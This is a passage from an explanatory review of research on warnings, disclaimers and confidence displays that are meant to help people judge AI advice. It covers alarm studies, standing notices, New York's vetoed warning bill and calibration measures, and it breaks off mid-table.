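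General caution also has risks, since doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following any of the systems. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors wrote plans for some of the cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's. A warning that made these doctors trust every answer less would probably have led them to leave out more good advice.

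### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a detector, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it goes off, and reliance means not taking precautions while the alarm is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than following an adviser. A chatbot user complies with a warning when she checks the answer that carries it, and relies on the detector's silence when she accepts an answer that has no warning without checking it.

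Ideally, these two responses would be independent. Compliance would depend only on how likely an answer with a warning is to be wrong, and reliance on the absence of a warning only on how likely an answer without one is to be right. A user who knew that her detector gave many false alarms but never missed a mistake would then take its warnings lightly and completely trust any answer it didn't flag.

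Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people don't behave like this. They asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no alarm for the gauge, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

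Misses did not damage compliance, but false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance on the alarm's silence. Students whose alarm missed most failures reacted to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they looked at the gauge before responding. They also followed the target less well while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge then too, although their alarm never missed a failure.

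One possible reason is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tried to rule this out by making both equally noticeable. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw a signal, red to indicate that it contained a 3 and green to indicate that it didn't, and after each answer they learned whether they were right. In two groups, 90% of the green signals were correct. The group whose red signals were 95% correct relied on the green ones, but the group whose red signals were 75% correct showed no sign of doing so. Changing the accuracy of the green signals had no clear effect on how people responded to the red ones.

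Students in every group would have done better by always following the signals than they did by combining them with what they saw. They gave the signals too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They had to look at each image anyway, whereas the students in Skitka's simulated flight had to look away from another task to check the gauges.

False alarms could have a similar effect on a chatbot's user. If the woman whose chatbot has a 5% error rate stops trusting the detector when it gives no warning and checks all 1,000 answers, she spends 2,000 minutes instead of 870. If she ignores its warnings and checks nothing, she loses 3,000 minutes to the 50 mistakes.

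### Crying wolf

People who experience many false alarms may respond to true ones more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, but it doesn't always happen. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records of 497 alerts that warned air traffic controllers about possible conflicts between aircraft, and 47% were false. But controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers often acted before the alert went off.

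The checking rule suggests why. When about half of all alerts are true and a mistake could cause a collision, a controller has good reason to check. Controllers also watch the traffic themselves, so they can quickly tell whether an alert is genuine. A chatbot user who gets a warning about a drug interaction may not be able to judge the danger herself, and it could take her half an hour to reach a pharmacist.

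Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns them about drug interactions and allergies. They override many of these alerts, but an override rate, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether they were wrong to do so. If only ten of 100 alerts matter, doctors who override only the other 90 have made no mistakes. Safety researchers nevertheless often cite the overrides as a case of crying wolf.

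In laboratory experiments, people often respond to a share of alarms that roughly matches the share that are true, a habit known as probability matching. This is usually a poor strategy, though it feels like a sensible compromise between obeying all alarms and ignoring them. If 30% of warnings are true and the woman checks a random 30% of them, she finds only 12 of the 50 mistakes, and her total loss is about 2,360 minutes. Every warning is worth checking by her own cut-off, so she should check them all.

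### False alarms that people understand

How people react to a false alarm also depends on whether they can see why it happened. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested 64 people in a driving simulator. A quarter of them had no collision alarm, and another quarter had one that went off only for five real hazards. For the other half, the alarm went off 12 more times, so only 29% of its warnings were needed, almost the same proportion as for the chatbot with a 5% error rate.

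Half of the drivers with extra alarms got them at random. The other half got them during a visible event, such as another vehicle parking, that could have become dangerous but didn't. Lees and Lee call this second kind "unnecessary alarms", and they had a very different effect from the random ones.

| | Accurate alarm | Extra alarms with a visible cause | Extra alarms at random |
|---|---|---|---|
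| Share of alarms needed | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers whose extra alarms had a visible cause trusted their system about as much as drivers with the accurate system did. They also braked more often than any other group when real hazards developed gradually. Drivers with random alarms slowed down less and were more likely to have to swerve. In the one emergency that developed suddenly, the type of alarm made no measurable difference.

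The main drive lasted only about 27 minutes, and Lees and Lee warn that drivers might eventually find even understandable alarms annoying. Still, the result is encouraging for AI advisers that rarely make errors, because most warnings about their answers will be false. A red flag beside a correct answer about income tax would seem random. A warning that the answer may use last year's rates would make sense to the user even if the rates hadn't changed, and it would tell her what to check. But the drivers could see for themselves that the other vehicle was only parking, whereas a plausible reason could persuade a user who can't check an answer to reject a correct one.

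### How good a detector has to be

An unreliable detector can be worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerts, draws on earlier research, including a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, to suggest that this can happen when reliability drops below about 75%. People depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but below that level they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

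This figure is difficult to apply to warnings about AI advice. If reliability means the share of answers that a detector classifies correctly, the detector described above is about 90% reliable at an error rate of 5%, although 70% of its warnings are false. At the same error rate, a detector that never gave a warning would be useless but 95% reliable. Sensitivity, the measure introduced earlier for people checking an AI's work, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. A reliability of 75% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.35, and the detector described above has a sensitivity of about 2.1. By that standard, it is good enough to use even when most of its warnings are false. But people differ in how well they spot mistakes unaided, so an expert might need a better detector than a novice.

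### Setting the threshold and grading the alarm

A designer can usually adjust how readily a detector gives warnings. The next table shows three settings with roughly the same sensitivity, again for 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong. The last row assumes the user checks every answer with a warning and no others.

| | Cautious setting | Middle setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 94% | 80% | 50% |
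| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Number of warnings | 332 | 135 | 44 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 14% | 30% | 57% |
| Minutes lost to checks and mistakes | 844 | 870 | 1,588 |

The cautious setting is slightly better than the middle one if she checks all 332 answers. If she tires of the false alarms and checks only half of the answers, chosen at random, her loss rises to about 1,920 minutes. The strict setting would then be better, as long as she acted on all 44 of its warnings.

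In an experiment with a simulated chemical plant, participants did sums while an alarm flagged containers of chemicals as faulty. They couldn't check whether it was right. When 43% of alarms were true, most people responded to only some of them. When a stricter setting raised this to 69%, they responded to nearly all of them. On its own, the stricter alarm missed more faults, but people using it let fewer through. The best setting might be different for someone who can check a warning in two minutes.

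Graded alarms can keep the hits of a cautious setting while separating strong warnings from mild ones. For example, a designer could combine the middle and strict settings so that the 44 answers that trigger both get a strong warning and the other 91 get a mild one. About 57% of the answers with a strong warning would be wrong, compared with 16% of those with a mild one. If checking meant a 20-minute trip to a pharmacist to avoid an hour's loss, the trip would be worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 33%, which would be true only for answers with a strong warning.

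In another experiment with the simulated plant, people did treat the two grades differently. When they couldn't check, they responded to 99% of the strong alarms and 31% of the mild ones, and made fewer wrong decisions than people with a single type of alarm. When they could check, they checked 92% of the mild alarms and 37% of the strong ones, and acted immediately on most of the strong alarms they didn't check. Here the grades didn't reduce wrong decisions, but they left people more time for their sums.

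More warning levels don't necessarily help. When researchers added a third level of alarm, most people ignored the lowest level, and half of them responded to the middle level almost as consistently as to the highest. Someone using an AI adviser may likewise need only as many levels as she has ways to respond, such as accepting an answer, checking it or asking somebody else.

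## Standing notices that the AI can make mistakes

ChatGPT's warning is a single line of small print that stays the same whatever the user asks. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on lawyers' use of language models, quotes the line as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and refers to the "important information" that users are meant to verify. Some chatbots don't show such a line. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that X's chatbot Grok has a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type their questions.

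Such a notice can't single out the wrong answers, but it could still change how people treat all of them.

### How a notice could work

Most people probably know that chatbots make mistakes, and for them a notice can only be a reminder. It might make them trust every answer a little less, which would lead them to reject some correct answers too, or it might prompt them to check the answer they are reading.

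Several steps lie between noticing a warning and making a better decision. In a review of research on AI advisers, described by Analysis Group (2026), O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey distinguish three things that other researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is using it in a decision.

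Suppose a woman with a headache asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The notice makes her sceptical, but the pharmacy is shut for the night, so she follows the answer anyway. Another night, the notice prompts her to check the leaflet, which confirms the answer, and she follows it with more confidence than before. A researcher who measured only scepticism would call the notice a success on the first night, even though it didn't change what she did. On the second night the notice worked as it should by prompting her to check, but a researcher who measured only reliance would call it a failure because she still followed the answer.

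Notices may also lose their effect over time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research problems, cites OpenAI for the point that users can become desensitised to disclaimers. This is plausible, since a woman who has cooked 200 decent meals from recipes with the same notice underneath has learned that the notice rarely precedes a bad meal. The survey proposes using different colours for different grades of disclaimer. That would help only if the grades matched the risk, and the notice would then change from case to case rather than being a standing one.

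A notice may still work after people have stopped reading it. Someone who no longer sees the "mind the step" sign at her office may still remember the step, and a chatbot user may likewise have learned for good that chatbots make mistakes. But to prompt a user to check an answer, the notice has to get her attention when she is about to act on it, so this is the effect that repetition seems most likely to destroy.

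### Law school questions and jars of chickpeas

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a standing notice with two other ways of making people more careful. Each of 400 American crowdworkers answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers. Bo and colleagues chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong on the LSAT questions, and on the jars it ranged from far too low to far too high.

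Participants saw the advice in one of four forms. The first group got GPT-4o's answer with an explanation. The second group got the same text followed by a disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the chatbot might not have the full context. For the third group, Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the conclusion, so they had to work out which option the argument supported or do the last step of the calculation.

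The table shows how often people followed the advice when it differed from their first answer. For the jars, people "followed" the advice if they moved more than halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and advice was "good" if it would have improved the estimate.

| | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
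| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Conclusion withheld | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, all three changes made people follow less of the wrong advice. But people who saw highlights or had to find the conclusion themselves also seemed to follow less of the right advice, although these drops could be due to chance. The disclaimer cut over-reliance by 12 points, with no sign that people followed less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, the only clear improvement in the experiment.

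A ratio like this can mislead because it can rise when people simply follow less advice of both kinds. Someone who follows 6% of right advice and 3% of wrong advice scores 2 while ignoring nearly all of it. That didn't happen here, since the gap between the two rates also grew, from 10 percentage points with plain advice to 27 with the disclaimer.

In the jar task, none of the changes improved the ratio. The disclaimer led people to give the advice less weight overall, and withholding the conclusion left them following good and bad advice equally often. Many of them apparently didn't think the last step of the sum was worth doing. The highlights had little effect at the halfway mark, but they made people less willing to adopt the AI's number outright. When the advice was good, 30% of people who saw the highlights adopted its number, compared with 47% of those who saw plain advice.

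None of the changes made people measurably more accurate on either task. On the LSAT questions, participants got 36% right on their own and 46% after advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always sided with the AI when only it was right and kept their own answer when only they were right. One reason why less over-reliance didn't raise the scores is that Bo and colleagues define it more broadly than Schemmer and colleagues do, by including people whose first answer was also wrong. Somebody who rejects the AI's wrong answer and keeps a different wrong answer counts as a success on this definition, but she gets no more marks. Bo and colleagues defend this by arguing that she may at least learn something from doing the work.

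Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice between the AI's answer and their own than when they had made the right one. When each group was considered separately, this was clear only for those who saw highlights. The disclaimer group was the only one in which people who followed the AI gained less confidence when its advice was wrong than when it was right. All three changes made the advice seem less helpful, and the highlights also made it seem less accurate.

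People who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice, relative to their time on the question, as people who saw plain advice. The highlights slowed people down, and withholding the conclusion nearly doubled the relative time on the jar questions, but people who spent longer on the advice didn't necessarily use it better.

### Why one sentence might help on one task only

The same disclaimer appeared under every answer, so it couldn't have shown participants which answers were wrong. But the LSAT questions contained all the information participants needed to find the wrong answers themselves. One question said that cyclists who always wear helmets have fewer collisions, yet laws that make everyone wear helmets don't reduce collisions. Participants had to pick the statement that best explained this, and the correct one was that only very careful riders wear helmets when the law doesn't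 require it. Participants could reread the passage and check whether the AI's choice explained both facts.

Participants could not check the jar estimates this way. In one version of the advice, GPT-4o assumed that the chickpea jar was 10 centimetres tall and 6 wide, and calculated that it held about 544 chickpeas, when it actually held 403. Participants had only photographs to check this against, and most of the chickpeas were out of sight. A reminder to verify could only lead them to trust the number less, whether it was good or bad.

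If this explanation is right, a standing notice reduces discrimination loss when the reader can judge the answer herself, and otherwise only lowers her reliance. Two earlier results fit this. Pilots who knew that their display was imperfect used it better when they could also see the raw data, and in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, showing a single accuracy figure for all the hotel reviews was associated with a smaller discrimination loss. Bo and colleagues' explanation is slightly different. They think the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice.

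The timings don't fit either account well. If the disclaimer sent people back to the passage, they should have taken longer, but their times barely changed. They may have thought more critically in about the same time, or the result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio 12 times, across three interventions and several ways of counting reliance, and only this comparison was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). It also rests on just two LSAT questions.

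Whether a notice helps also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong, whereas a good chatbot might be wrong 5% of the time. On the jars, the disclaimer seemed to make people follow 6 percentage points less of the good advice and 8 points less of the bad. If a notice had that effect on a user of the chatbot, then out of 100 pieces of advice, 95 of them good, she would reject about 5.7 more good ones and 0.4 more bad ones. If it had the effect found on the LSAT questions, she would follow more of the good advice and less of the bad. A company that puts the same notice under every answer will presumably get both effects.

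Participants saw the disclaimer four times in a session that typically lasted under ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer's effect would last over months of use. Bo and colleagues suspect it may not, and they think disclaimers may work best for new users or for tools that people use only occasionally.

### Students, patients and readers

Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, had already tried a similar notice in a Canadian university course on databases. The 199 students answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answers with a GPT-4 tutor. Half of the students received replies that included a reminder to double-check them. The tutor did badly on this question, and after consulting it, students lost a tenth of a mark on average but became more confident in their answers.

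Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which may mean they questioned the tutor more closely. But because the tutor misled them so often, students who had merely become suspicious of everything would also have lost fewer marks. The experiment can't show whether the reminders would have led students to reject good advice from a better tutor.

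The reminders had no measurable effect on how much the students trusted the tutor. Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, compared disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations with an authoritative style of writing. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, summarise the outcome: the disclaimers didn't alter people's trust, but the assertiveness of the chatbot's style did. In a dissertation on science writing by AI, Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, likewise found that information about AI's strengths or limitations hardly changed how readers judged AI-generated texts. The dissertation includes three experiments on disclaimers, which appeared separately as *Always Check Important Information!*

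These results make notices look less effective than they are, because a notice can change people's behaviour without changing their ratings of trust. In the classroom, there was some sign of an effect in the students' marks but not in their ratings.

A notice might even make people trust a chatbot more. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts about money, health and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, bold type or a banner, or with none. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. This is plausible, since people often trust someone who admits to occasional mistakes. But the survey gives little evidence of such a trap. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was between 3.2 and 3.4 for texts with a disclaimer and 3.1 for texts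 without one, so the question did not measure the disclaimer's influence.

An older study of spoken medical advice gives stronger evidence that people can respond to a notice. Bickmore (2021) had 32 people ask four conversational assistants for advice. Those who heard a disclaimer were much more likely to say that they would contact a health professional before acting. They only stated an intention, and a person who calls a doctor about every answer gets little benefit from the assistant. But the study shows that a notice can influence what people plan to do about their scepticism, at least the first few times they hear it and when they know whom to ask.

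### Disclaimers are vanishing from medical answers

Chatbots can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself, such as a statement that they are no substitute for a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched for disclaimers in the output of models released between 2022 and 2025. They tested the models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions).

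| | Earliest models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Models that interpret images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

By 2025, most of the models gave no disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this a loss and want disclaimers that adapt to the clinical context of each answer.

How much the decline matters depends on which answers used to carry the disclaimers. If they were spread at random, users have lost some general reminders but no information about particular answers. The decline has also removed a source of confusion, because somebody who saw a disclaimer under one answer in four might have taken the other three to be safe. If the models tended to add disclaimers to the answers they were likely to get wrong, users have lost a rough guide to which answers to doubt, which is much more valuable than a general reminder. We can't tell from these percentages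 which it was. Either way, someone who asks about a rash now depends more on the small print under the chat window, which is the same for every question.

### What the law requires

New York came close to making these notices compulsory. The State Senate's *A. 3411--B* would have required anyone who owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" that its outputs may be inaccurate. Two lawmakers introduced the bill after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues. The legislature passed it on 9 March 2026, and according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), it would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law.

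Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026, after trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against it. Campbell reports that Hochul objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would also have covered artistic work nobody expects to be factual, and that she thought the bill might violate constitutional protections for free speech. Clyde Vanel, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes to agree on a compromise with her in 2027.

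Hochul's practical objection has some merit. People will learn to skip a notice that accompanies fairy tales as well as drug doses. The bill also may not have done much for the lawmakers who inspired it, because someone who read the false allegations above a notice would have known that the chatbot sometimes makes things up, but not that it had made up these allegations.

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach to systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that banks use to decide who gets a loan. Article 14 requires companies to build these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The requirement protects loan applicants through the loan officer, and would not usually cover someone who asks a chatbot about ringworm. The duties don't apply yet, because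 an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. When Skitka taught students about it before their simulated flights, the students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the computer failed to announce. Similarly, the power to override a system doesn't help a loan officer who hasn't noticed that something is missing.

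The AI Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This is a different kind of notice, and on its own it may do little to make people careful. In an experiment on political persuasion, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people who were told only that it was an AI as much as it persuaded people who weren't told. People who were also told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and how, were persuaded less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and were more alert to its methods.

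The second group had a reason for caution that applied to the conversation they were having. "AI can make mistakes" is also a reason for caution, but a very general one. The experiment didn't test whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones, so more specific notices may still make people indiscriminately cautious.

### Fair warning or shifted blame

The best argument for standing notices is that they are little trouble for companies or readers. A company can add one without building a detector, and in the experiment with the LSAT questions it took readers hardly any extra time. It is also fair to tell new users that the product makes mistakes. And because the notice is always there, nobody can take its absence as a sign that an answer is safe, as they could with a selective warning.

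Critics reply that the notice does more for the company than for the user. If a wrong answer harms a user, the company can argue that it told them to check. *Caveat Lector* questions whether small print deals adequately with over-reliance, and assumes, without measuring it, that most users will ignore both the notice and the company's contract terms. The experiments give some reason to think this assumption is too pessimistic. But if it is right, the notice shifts responsibility to users who don't know they have accepted it.

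Even people who read a notice telling them to verify important information may be unable to do so. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a man who asks a chatbot about his rash because he can't afford a doctor may have no way to check the answer except by asking another chatbot.

Some of the database students objected to having to check the tutor's answers. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor's mistakes would count against the tutor and not the student. Others asked for help with checking, such as references to the textbook or lectures, and one would have liked the tutor to give its confidence in each answer as a percentage.

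## Confidence scores and highlighted words

The student who asked for a percentage wanted to know which answers to doubt. A standing notice can't show this, but a confidence display might. It shows the system's confidence, usually as a number, a bar or coloured words. Users can also choose their own cut-off, so someone might accept a recipe at 70% but check a drug dose at anything below 99%. Whether this works depends on what the number measures.

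### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used these probabilities to colour the words of an answer. For a word made of several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. If the three pieces of a word had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the word would score the cube root of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.71, and the display would show 29% uncertainty.

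A token probability shows how likely the model was to write that token, and this depends on wording as well as fact. A chatbot could tell a man with ringworm to "use", "apply" or "try" an antifungal cream. If each word has a probability of about a third, whichever one appears will look doubtful, although all three give the same advice. A mistake that thousands of websites repeat may get a very high probability. Each probability also depends on the words before it. If a chatbot names the wrong drug and then gives the usual dose of that drug, the dose may look almost certain.

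Another method is to ask the model for a percentage, as Villavicencio and colleagues did for their whole-answer display. Anyone can ask for this percentage, and it covers the answer as a whole. But it is also generated text, and a model may write "95%" mainly because people tend to write such numbers after similar-sounding answers.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If a chatbot diagnoses ringworm eight times out of ten and eczema twice, ringworm scores 80%. Answers are grouped by meaning, so a choice between "use" and "apply" doesn't lower the score. But this method measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. It also takes ten answers' worth of computing to score one.

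All three methods depend on the model itself. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) mentions the alternative of comparing each claim with outside sources. This can catch mistakes the model makes consistently, if the sources cover the claim and are right.

### When 80% means 80%

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives 80%, for example, 80% should be right. Researchers often measure how far a model falls short of this with the expected calibration error. They put answers with similar scores into groups and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. Then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

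expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers × gap between confidence and share right)

Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 15, or 12 percentage points. This adviser is overconfident, because its average confidence is 85% but only 73% of its answers are right. But its scores are useful, because answers with higher scores are right more often. Somebody who learned that "95%" meant 85% could use the scores quite well.

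Suppose another adviser also gets 73 answers right and gives every answer a score of 73%. Its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones because, like a standing notice, they are the same for every answer.

The area under the ROC curve measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the scores separate them perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. In these examples, the area is about 0.70 for the overconfident adviser and 0.5 for the perfectly calibrated one.

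A chatbot can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on a particular subject. Suppose it gives a confidence score of 80% to 50 answers about cooking, of which 48 are right, and to 50 answers about medicines, of which 32 are right. Across all 100 answers, 80% are right, which matches the score, but only 64% of the answers about medicines are right.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (May 2025) reports that language models were far more overconfident than people on tasks that required reasoning. People who saw the models' answers became more accurate on average but also more biased, because they didn't discount the advice enough. Current models may do better. Villavicencio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that confidence scores often remain high when the answer is wrong, but the model they used, GPT-4o mini, came out in 2024. Neither paper is a good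 guide to how well the best models of late 2026 are calibrated.

### People follow the score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. According to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, participants were more likely to trust recommendations with scores above 80% and were more sceptical of those below 60%.

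Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when confidence scores are misleading. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five, the label was medium.

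Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right advice was labelled high-confidence or wrong advice low-confidence, but by only 2 points where the labels were reversed. People whose first answer was wrong usually switched to right advice if it was labelled high-confidence, but usually rejected it if it was labelled low-confidence. People whose first answer was right were also more likely to switch to wrong advice if it had a high-confidence label.

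Fregosi and colleagues call the labels that fitted "well-calibrated", but their experiment is about separating right advice from wrong. A perfectly calibrated adviser that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers will still get about ten wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it can't show whether the labels did more good than harm. People followed the labels even though the labels were almost worthless as a guide, fitting on eight puzzles and misleading on seven.

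Confidence scores may help even when they are inaccurate. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who suggest that deliberately exaggerated confidence can sometimes improve performance. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight. But a user who discovered the exaggeration would have reason to doubt every score she saw afterwards.

The best evidence for confidence displays comes from Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. They asked 445 people to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a student would pass or fail. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and its uncertainty. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measuring how much the model's output varied.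 People who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions than people who saw only the prediction. In a second experiment, with 600 people, it made no meaningful difference whether the display used a needle or dots, or showed a single estimate or a whole distribution.

Marusich and colleagues' uncertainty display had two advantages that a chatbot's would lack. The researchers already knew the right answers, so before showing the display to participants they could confirm that the uncertainty was higher where the model was wrong. Participants also found out after each of 40 decisions whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to rely on an uncertain prediction. A chatbot's makers don't know the right answer to most users' questions, and a user who asks about a rash may never find out whether it was ringworm.

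### Something to fall back on

Marusich and colleagues' result shows that an informative score can help, but the gain can be small even for people who use the score perfectly. A woman who would get 60% of the questions right on her own would get 73 right by following every answer from the overconfident adviser in the table. Her best policy is to use her own judgment on the ten questions where the adviser's score is lowest. She would then get six of those right instead of four, for a total of 75.

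Even that small gain depends on her doing as well on those ten questions as on the others. If they are hard for her too and she can get only four right, the score doesn't help her. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes Zhang and colleagues' result to this problem, because their participants also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. It would be unfair to blame those participants for misusing the scores, since they had nothing better to use.

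The score is much more useful to someone who can check the answers. If the woman looked up the 40 answers with scores of 75% or less, and looking up a wrong answer always revealed the mistake, she would catch 18 of the 27 wrong answers. If she looked up 40 answers at random, she would catch about 11.

People and models may be unsure about different things. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* found a correlation of only 0.082 between people's average confidence and the models'. This is encouraging because people may be confident about some of the questions that are difficult for a model, but their confidence only helps if they are also right.

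A person's confidence can create another problem. *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* describes an argument by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that even a calibrated score may prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. She will naturally trust a prediction more when she and the AI are both more confident in it. This goes wrong if predictions in which both are less confident are true more often. The maximum alignment error is the worst case of this kind:

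maximum alignment error = largest value of [P(true | lower confidence) − P(true | higher confidence)]

Here "lower" means that neither the AI's confidence nor the person's is above its level in the "higher" case. For example, suppose 70% of patients have ringworm when the AI and the doctor are both fairly confident of it, and 80% have it when both are less confident. The alignment error is then at least ten percentage points. The AI's scores could still be calibrated across all patients, but a doctor who prescribed the cream only when both were fairly confident would be treating the group less likely to have ringworm.

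The effect of displaying confidence also depends on how good the adviser is. In one pair of experiments, it made people more accurate when the AI was better than the average person and less accurate when the AI was worse. It also led people to rely more on the weaker AI. If the same happens with chatbots, merely showing a percentage could make a bad one seem more credible.

### Doubt about answers, steps and words

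Most of these experiments gave each prediction one score. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, and a single percentage doesn't show which ones are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore compared displays with different amounts of detail. They asked 192 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all had degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could click on links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

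All four groups saw the same answer text. The first group saw it with no display. The second also saw a red bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. The third saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the words of the answer shaded in red, with darker shades for less probable words.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
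|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

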